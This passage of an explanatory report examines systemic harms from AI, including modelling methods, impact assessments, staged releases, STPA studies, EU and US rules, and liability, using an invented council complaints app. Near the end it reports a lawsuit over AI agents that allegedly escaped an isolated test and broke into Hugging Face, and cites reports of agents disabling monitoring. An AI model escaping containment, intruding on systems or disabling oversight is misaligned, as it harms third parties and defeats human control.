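The complaints app has one loop of each kind. Longer waits cause more reminders, which lengthen the wait. Longer waits also make some people give up, which shortens the queue. Anyone who looked only at the queue would welcome the second effect, although some of those who gave up had valid complaints.

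To get numbers, analysts turn the drawing into a stock and flow diagram. A stock is something that accumulates, such as borrowers or unanswered letters, and flows add to it or drain it. In the lending example the number of borrowers at time t is

O(t) = O₀ + ∫ (r − p − f) dt,

where O₀ is the number at the start, r is the rate at which people receive loans, p the rate at which they pay them off and f the rate at which they default. A computer can then run the model forward. Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending and changed the lender's policy in year 10, either by accepting lower scores or by giving borrowers with low scores longer to repay. Both changes raised the lender's profits. Because the model also tracks the borrowers' average score, the same run can show how they fare.

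In these diagrams, a small cloud marks each place where people or things enter or leave the model. Borrowers who default go into a cloud, which means the model assumes they have no further effect on lending. Modelers call questioning such assumptions "challenging the clouds." Martin and colleagues also warn against leaving out a factor because nobody has data on it, since that amounts to assuming it has no effect.

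### Simulated residents

Stock and flow models represent people as averages. An agent-based simulation, like the market and city traffic simulations in earlier sections, gives each person a rule to follow and calculates the total from what they all do. The difference matters when people copy one another.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example in 1978, of a crowd that may or may not riot. In the council's version, there are 100 residents, each of whom complains once enough others have. One resident will complain without seeing any other complaints, one needs to see one, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first resident complains, which prompts the next, and eventually all 100 complain. If the resident who needed to see one complaint instead needs to see two, the first resident complains and nobody follows, so the council gets one letter even though the average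 resident is almost the same.

A simulation can show a company that a surge of letters to the council is possible, but it can rarely predict whether one will happen, because no survey could measure people's thresholds for taking part precisely enough. A modeler should run the simulation thousands of times with different guesses for those thresholds and report how often the council is overwhelmed. Even that figure depends on the rules the modeler chose. If the simulated residents cannot share letters with their neighbors, the surge will never appear.

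### Impact assessments

Most organizations that assess effects on society use a simpler method, a structured document or questionnaire. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on what an AI impact assessment should contain, including the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the people it may affect, and the likely benefits and harms to individuals and society. It also advises organizations on when to repeat the assessment. Because the standard is only guidance, each organization decides how widely to look for effects.

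Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate certain decisions. Their answers about the decision, the data and the people affected add points to a score, which places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement. If a department reports enough safeguards, the tool reduces the score by 15%, which can move the system down a level.

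A score is easy to compare and audit, but this one depends on what the department reports about itself. The form also assumes that the department owns the system. It would have suited Robodebt, but not the complaints app, which the council did not buy and which makes no decisions. The council might first learn of the app from the mail it receives.

The answers in an assessment matter as much as the questions. The Dutch register recorded, without details, that Avola had undergone two assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights. The city let de Troya and colleagues read the second. One question was which measures of error the city used, and the answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the document, and a municipal employee attributed its gaps to a lack of expertise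 or resources. Even so, a resident who saw in the register that the assessments had been done would reasonably have assumed that somebody had counted the errors.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, similarly criticize checklists because their yes-or-no answers rarely tell a developer what to do next. They propose borrowing the assurance case from aviation. This is a written argument, checked by experts, in which evidence must support each claim, such as an error count for the claim that errors are rare.

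### Releasing in stages

Developers can also release a system gradually and watch what happens. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019 and looking for misuse in between. By the end, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That finding was reasonable for GPT-2, but OpenAI could not have used it to predict the surge of AI-written letters, which came years later with better models.

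How a company divides a release affects which harms it can detect. If the complaints app goes to 5% of its expected users in every city, each council gets about three extra complaints a week, or 90 minutes' work. Staff have 20 spare hours a week, so the queue doesn't grow until two-thirds of the expected users have joined. If the company instead opens the app to everyone in one city, after about ten weeks the wait there reaches a week. That is more than half a year before the reminders begin to triple the queue's growth.

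The company also has to measure something outside its product, because ratings and error reports would look fine in both releases. Useful measures include the council's waiting time, the share of complaints it upholds, and the number of complaints from people who do not use the app. The company should agree with the council beforehand on the level at which it will pause new sign-ups, because a growing user base makes it tempting to explain away a bad number. The department behind Robodebt went ahead despite the results of its pilot.

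A one-city release can still miss harm. The city may have unusually well-staffed offices, and effects that cross cities, such as more appeals to a national ombudsman, would stay small. Some effects also take longer to appear than a company is likely to wait. The pricing software at German petrol stations took about a year to raise margins.

### What trials of STPA on AI have found

Researchers applied STPA to machine learning well before today's AI agents. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and her co-authors used it to look for social and ethical risks in developing text-to-image software. They also tried failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method for identifying how each component or step could fail.

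Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the four steps mostly still applied. The main difficulty was that an AI system can change roles. The sepsis model is a source of information if doctors may ignore its warnings, but if the hospital requires them to act on those warnings, the same software is in effect controlling the doctors.

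The clearest result concerns the sepsis model. It could pass an accuracy audit, and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted or misread an alert. The hazard appears only when the analyst considers the model and the doctor together. Another result is a kind of scenario that traditional STPA seldom considers, in which a system's abilities change through retraining or wider use and outgrow its safeguards.

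Rismani and colleagues included losses of creativity and diversity in their analysis of image generators, which are close to systemic harm. But they drew the last boundary around the making and publishing of a single piece of work, such as one storyboard, because people could control the hazards there. This follows the handbook's advice to draw the boundary around what designers control, but it makes it hard to find a harm that comes from millions of images together. The advice suits a reactor, whose owner controls nearly everything that could release radiation, but an AI company may control only a small part of what turns its product's output into damage.

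In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an existing safety argument for an AI agent working inside a company and concluded that the method can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss.

None of these studies followed a system after release to see which hazards materialized. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, noted that without a systematic review it was unclear how well the versions of STPA adapted to machine learning worked. The studies also depend heavily on the analyst. In *From Silos to Systems*, one researcher carried out all three analyses before her co-authors reviewed them. For the sepsis model she had one meeting and a published article, while for insulin she met two researchers every month for eight months. A different analyst might have produced different lists, and Rismani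 and colleagues recommend using several analysts and comparing their results.

### Comparisons with real accidents

Evidence from older industries is better but comes mostly from STPA's supporters. The handbook reports that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists one such blind study, in which the Electric Power Research Institute tested several methods on a reactor's emergency cooling system. According to a 2021 report for the NRC, independent research also supports STPA for hazards with systemic causes.

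A blind test is much more convincing than an analysis by someone who already knows what happened, but it can favor the method that lists the most causes. A list of 200 causes is more likely to include the right one than a list of 20, but it also gives users more to sort through. A fair comparison would report how many causes each method named.

Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is little work to prevent four incidents, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the incidents were outages within a system that Google owned and understood.

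The older methods are not on firmer ground. *An STPA Primer* (2013) remarks that few of them have had a scientific evaluation either.

### Plausible harms and real ones

A less demanding approach is to help developers imagine harms during design. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that do this. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures might affect different people. BLIP collects the undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles. Farsight shows a developer reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt she is writing. These tools make harms concrete, and a developer who sees a news story about a similar product may well change her design. Their weakness is that past incidents are a poor guide to new kinds of harm, such as navigation apps filling side streets with traffic, which would not have appeared in any incident report in 2010.

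Language models can also write the whole list of possible harms. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on harms reported in the news and compared it with GPT-4, then a leading model. Their lists were similar in quality, and the larger models seemed biased toward a narrower range of harms. The researchers judged whether the lists were coherent, well structured, relevant and plausible, but not whether the harms occurred. Much systemic harm seems implausible until it happens. Newer models would probably write better lists, but the problem of how to score them would remain.

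Training a model on the news also biases it toward the harms journalists notice. A related study, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024), found very few mentions of existential threats in its sample of news about physical and digital harms. Slow harms that produce no single event may be missing for the same reason.

Some methods exclude harm outside the boundary from the start. *AI Mismatches* (2025) helps teams reject bad ideas before they build anything, by comparing how well a task needs to be done with how well a model is likely to do it. This is a sensible check on a tool for diagnosing disease. The paper states that its method does not aim to capture harm from misuse. The method would also be of little use for the complaints app, which does harm because it writes letters well.

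### Where to stop, and what to do with the list

An analyst who widens a system's boundary has to stop somewhere, and no method has a rule for where. Martin and colleagues rightly say that a model should contain everything relevant and nothing more, but this does not help an analyst who is still trying to find out what is relevant. A workable habit is to widen the boundary one step at a time and stop when a step no longer changes any decision. Adding the council's staff changed the reminders, for example, but adding the postal service probably would not change anything. This habit can miss an important effect two steps away if the first step changes no decision.

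An analysis can also go out of date. Suppose the council buys software that summarizes letters, cutting the time per complaint from 30 minutes to 15. The 220 weekly complaints now take 55 hours, so the queue disappears, and with it the main reason for limiting reminders. But a summary might omit that the tenant without heating has a newborn baby. The old analysis now overstates the risk from reminders and misses the risk from summaries, and the council has no reason to tell the company what it bought. Rismani and colleagues stress that analysts should repeat the analysis as systems change. With models changing every few months, many companies would have to do so several times a year.

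STPA's lists are also long. A control structure with 20 instructions, four questions about each and three sets of circumstances gives 240 possibilities, which would take one person six weeks at an hour each. If 12 of the 240 would really happen and the company has the budget to fix 20, choosing at random would prevent one of the 12 on average. A ranking that did five times better than chance would prevent five. The ranking matters as much as the list, and STPA doesn't provide one.

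Leveson and Thomas have good reason to leave probabilities out, since software and people do not fail at random as valves do. A manager may also use a made-up probability to dismiss a hazard. Still, a company has to fix some hazards before others, and its staff will guess at the odds whether or not they write them down. If they do write them down, somebody can check the guesses later.

### A fair test of foresight

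Nuclear researchers have run a similar test on a narrower question. In a study described by the NRC, teams used different methods to predict how reactor crews would perform in emergencies. Real crews then faced those emergencies in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and independent experts compared the results with the predictions. Taylor, in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA*, reports that the predictions varied partly because some methods gave analysts too little help in working out how an emergency would unfold.

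A test for AI could follow the same plan. The organizers would choose perhaps 30 products shortly before release, including some that look harmless, so that the test would also measure false alarms. Several teams would study each product for the same number of hours. One would use STPA, one would draw maps with outsiders, one would rely on a language model, and one would think about the product without a set method. Each team would submit up to 20 harms, with a probability, a date and a measurement that would settle whether the harm had occurred. For example, "The median wait for a reply will double within 18 months" would qualify, but "Trust in councils will suffer" would be too vague.

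The organizers could score each team's probabilities by their average squared error, where lower is better. Suppose a team lists 20 harms and four occur. It scores 0.8 if it was certain of all 20, 0.16 if it gave each a 20% chance, and 0.026 if it gave 70% to the four that occurred and 10% to the others. Because a team could do well by listing only easy cases, the organizers should also count the serious harms it missed.

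The missed harms are difficult to find. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which draws on databases of AI incidents, acknowledges that these records suffer from selection and reporting biases. A lawsuit is more likely to be recorded than a queue that grows by ten hours a week. The organizers would therefore have to measure waiting times, prices or complaint rates themselves, in places with and without the product.

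A forecast is hard to score if the company acts on it. If a team warns the company about the reminders and the company removes them, the queue never grows and the forecast looks wrong. The organizers could keep the lists sealed, but nobody should withhold a warning that people may die. Instead, they could pass on warnings of severe harm and leave those cases out of the scores. Researchers could get quicker results by giving teams the design documents of older products. However, analysts may remember what happened, and a language model would need training data that end before the release.

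The results would bear on the dispute between Perrow and Leveson. If teams using STPA regularly foresaw harms that the others missed, and ranked them near the top, Leveson's case would be much stronger. If every team missed the same harms, and those harms came from combinations that nobody had listed, the result would favor Perrow, and companies would do more good by spending money on slower releases and easier ways to reverse them than on longer analyses.

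## Who is responsible for harm that no single firm causes?

Some harm cannot be found by assessing one product at a time. Suppose ten companies sell complaints apps in the invented city, where the council's staff have 20 spare hours a week. Each app adds five letters a week, which take two and a half hours to answer. Each company checks this before release and correctly concludes that the office can cope with its letters. Together the apps add 25 hours of work a week, so the backlog grows by five hours' work each week.

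All ten assessments are accurate, but none predicts the queue. One remedy is to make developers assess their products' effects on society. The other is to let each company judge its own uses and have a public authority add them up.

### Developers or public authorities

Developers know their products before anyone else does and can still change them cheaply, but they have little reason to look beyond their customers unless the law requires it. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, while competition pushes them to build the most capable systems. The provider of a general-purpose model may be the only company able to see the total. If all ten apps use the same model to draft letters, the 50 extra letters all pass through that provider's computers.

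*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the law should require wider assessments. It distinguishes four sources of systemic risk: a single model that everyone relies on, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as the police. Testing one model in isolation can miss the last three.

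According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, public authorities should take responsibility for harm that no single firm causes. Policymakers should start from a particular harm and map the technology and organizations that contribute to it, while deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, would assess only their own uses. The reasoning is that harm often comes from how components interact, so each company can make its own component less hazardous without making anyone safer. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system around New Orleans, but the failed levee was only part of the reason nearly 1,400 people died. Weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed.

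The essay also argues that companies lack independence and don't represent the people they may harm. It cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that corporate routines can filter out the risk information that regulators want. This is a good reason to involve outsiders, but public bodies filter information too. For example, the department behind Robodebt never sent its head the written brief on the failed pilot.

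Other scholars cited in the essay reply that only companies have the expertise and money to do this work. Auditing advanced models could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU. The essay accepts that companies' expertise is necessary, but proposes that they bring in outside experts instead of assessing themselves alone.

AI companies also argue for shared responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of traffic and seat belt laws. The comparison is partly fair, but governments also required car manufacturers to install seat belts.

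In the ten-app example, neither side could do the job alone, because each would need the other's figures.

### What EU law counts as systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means a disruption that impairs all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the wider economy. The EU's AI Act defines it more narrowly. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must meet three conditions:

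- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the models.

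The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, quoted in the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), then requires the model's provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

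The word "specific" may exclude much of the harm described in earlier sections. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings and conclude that, as the law stands, even a large risk counts only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Small, old models can write a convincing complaint, so the risk of a flood of letters to public offices probably does not count.

The same reading creates a paradox with false statements. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 produced them at a rate of 40% and the newer GPT-4 at 29%. If people asked the newer model ten times as many questions, they would receive about seven times as many false answers, yet the risk would look less specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see a possible way around this, because better models' errors may be more convincing.

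They also object to the market condition, since harm to elections or to a minority's rights may have little measurable economic effect. They would drop both limits from the definition. Lawmakers could still restrict the duties to large companies for practical reasons, but should say so instead of implying that smaller models cannot cause systemic risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Providers that sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the code's examples include threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic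 processes. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), providers must also consider collusion and failures of coordination with other AI systems.

This comes close to covering harm that no single firm causes. But each provider examines its own model and decides which additional risks are serious enough to pursue, so ten providers could repeat the ten app companies' mistake.

### Feedback loops and platforms

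Article 15(4) of the AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses. The clause clearly applies to a credit model that learns about repayment only from applicants it approved.

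The clause appears among the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise describes feedback loops as one way a model's data can drift from what it was trained on. This approach does more to protect the model than to protect its environment. In the invented school, where predictions lowered some students' results, the stable model was accurate, so a developer could argue that its outputs were not biased. Navigation and complaints apps probably fall outside the clause because they are not on the list of high-risk uses.

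Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is broader. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services affect the spread of illegal content, fundamental rights, civic debate, elections, public security, public health, minors and gender-based violence. They must also consider how their recommendation software contributes to these effects. The complaint from Polish parties that Facebook's ranking rewarded attacks would belong in such an assessment.

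Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA to the AI Act because it has neither the "most advanced" condition nor the market condition. Critics say the DSA never defines systemic risk, which leaves the meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. The DSA refers to a service "and its related systems", and scholars disagree about whether that puts the legal boundary around the ranking software, the whole platform or the wider network. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario add that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each identify different risks by legitimate methods, and that regulators have no principled way to choose among them.

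When a platform builds in a general-purpose AI model, a recital in the AI Act presumes that the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act also covers the model, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the assessment examines the platform and the model together. A recommendation system can show millions of people a model's mistake that might otherwise have reached one user.

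Since July 2026 the EU's AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising AI built into these very large services. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The amendment that gave the office this role also delayed the feedback-loop clause.

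### Rules that look for a catastrophe

US rules either let companies set the boundary or cover only disasters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In the part called Map, an organization describes the setting in which it will use a system and the system's likely effects on individuals, groups and society. That boundary is wide, but an organization faces no penalty for drawing a narrower one.

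California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A harm like Robodebt, which affected hundreds of thousands of people over several years, would not qualify however large the total.

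New York's RAISE Act has drawn similar criticism. *Testimony* (2026), submitted for a state senate hearing that January, objected that the legislation addressed only disasters with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and ignored harm already happening. The act will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

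| Rule | Whom it binds | Wider effects it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Systemic risks, as the Act defines them | In force |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | Four named risks and any others the provider identifies | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning | Biased outputs that influence later inputs | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
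| DSA, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Four groups of effects on rights, politics and health | In force |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Effects on people and society | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophe from a single incident | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents | Starts January 1, 2027 |

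### Why liability fits poorly

Where no rule requires an assessment, the threat of a lawsuit might still make companies careful. But a person who sues usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the ten-app example, any eight of the ten identical apps would use up the staff's spare hours, so the queue would still grow if any one app were removed.

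A court could instead ask how much difference each company makes. Removing any one app cuts the growth of the queue from five hours a week to two and a half, so by this measure each company accounts for half the harm. If all ten paid on that basis, they would pay five times the damage in total.

Courts have sometimes divided the damages among firms instead. The drug DES had caused cancer in daughters of women who took it while pregnant, but the daughters could not show which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and have each pay according to its share of the market. Under this approach, each app company would pay a tenth. But unlike a DES pill, which could do harm by itself, the first 40 extra letters a week harm nobody, and residents have every right to send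 them. The tenant who waits longer for heating may also lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

Liability works better when a court can examine something the companies share, such as the landlords' software supplier in the rent cases.

### What California asks a court to decide

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order safer testing, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business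 Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state's evidence includes OpenAI's own warnings about AI cyberattacks over nearly a decade and signs of escape that its staff allegedly ignored or missed. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", and it says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

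Both descriptions could be true, because a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing how it will happen. In ordinary negligence cases, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. California did not plead negligence, but foreseeability still helps it argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading and that the danger of the tests outweighed their social value. If the court asks only whether a break-in was likely, OpenAI's warnings will count against the company. If the court asks whether anyone could have predicted this sequence of events, OpenAI has a defense much like Perrow's account of Three Mile Island.

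The case may also affect what companies are willing to write down. The complaint cites OpenAI's reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Leveson's list of safety assumptions could also become evidence, so a lawyer might advise a client to keep it short unless courts also give companies credit for acting on it. Saying too little is also risky, since the state accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency.

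Even a win for California would have little bearing on the ten apps, because one company ran the tests, its agents did the damage, and investigators could trace what happened. Every lab faces the problem, but that doesn't mean every lab caused this attack.

### Charges, insurance and shared reports

A charge makes it unnecessary to decide who caused the harm, because everyone who adds to the total pays. Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter and leave the inner city in the first half of 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In the invented town with the navigation app, a shortcut that saves eight minutes is worth $2 to a commuter who values time at $15 an hour, so a $2 toll on non-residents would remove the reason to take it.

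A council can charge only for what it can count. That includes cars, and perhaps letters, but nobody has a unit for lost trust in the news. If the council charged for each letter, the app companies would probably pass the cost on to residents, including those with valid complaints.

Insurance can make companies careful if insurers inspect them and charge more for risky practices. Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. An insurer expects about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same model and fail together, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred.

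If an accident at an American nuclear plant costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared pool, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. A few large AI companies could set up a similar pool for disasters with a clear date and cause. But liability insurance pays only when somebody is legally liable, so it leaves the same gap for slow harm that liability law does.

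Sharing reports of accidents and near misses has a better record as a way to learn. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing it on to other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system that shares such lessons across the industry.

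The EU's code takes a step in this direction. Its text, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The reports can include data on near misses. They go to the AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities, so other companies learn from them only if officials pass the lessons on. Officials also need time to read the reports, and American nuclear regulators lacked that time before Three Mile Island.

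Incident reports are poorly suited to slow harm. Under the code, they are supposed to give the start and end dates of each incident and the chain of events behind it, but a queue that grows by five hours a week has no obvious start, and none of the ten app companies has had an incident.

Regular counts would be more useful in that case. Each company could tell the council every month how many letters its app had sent, and the council could publish how many spare hours its staff had left. By the eighth app, the companies and the council would see that the hours had run out. The remaining companies could wait, or all ten could agree to send routine complaints through a short form that takes staff ten minutes instead of thirty. Fifty letters would then take just over eight hours a week. Competing companies might want an official to arrange this, since agreeing among themselves to hold back could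 get them into trouble under competition law.
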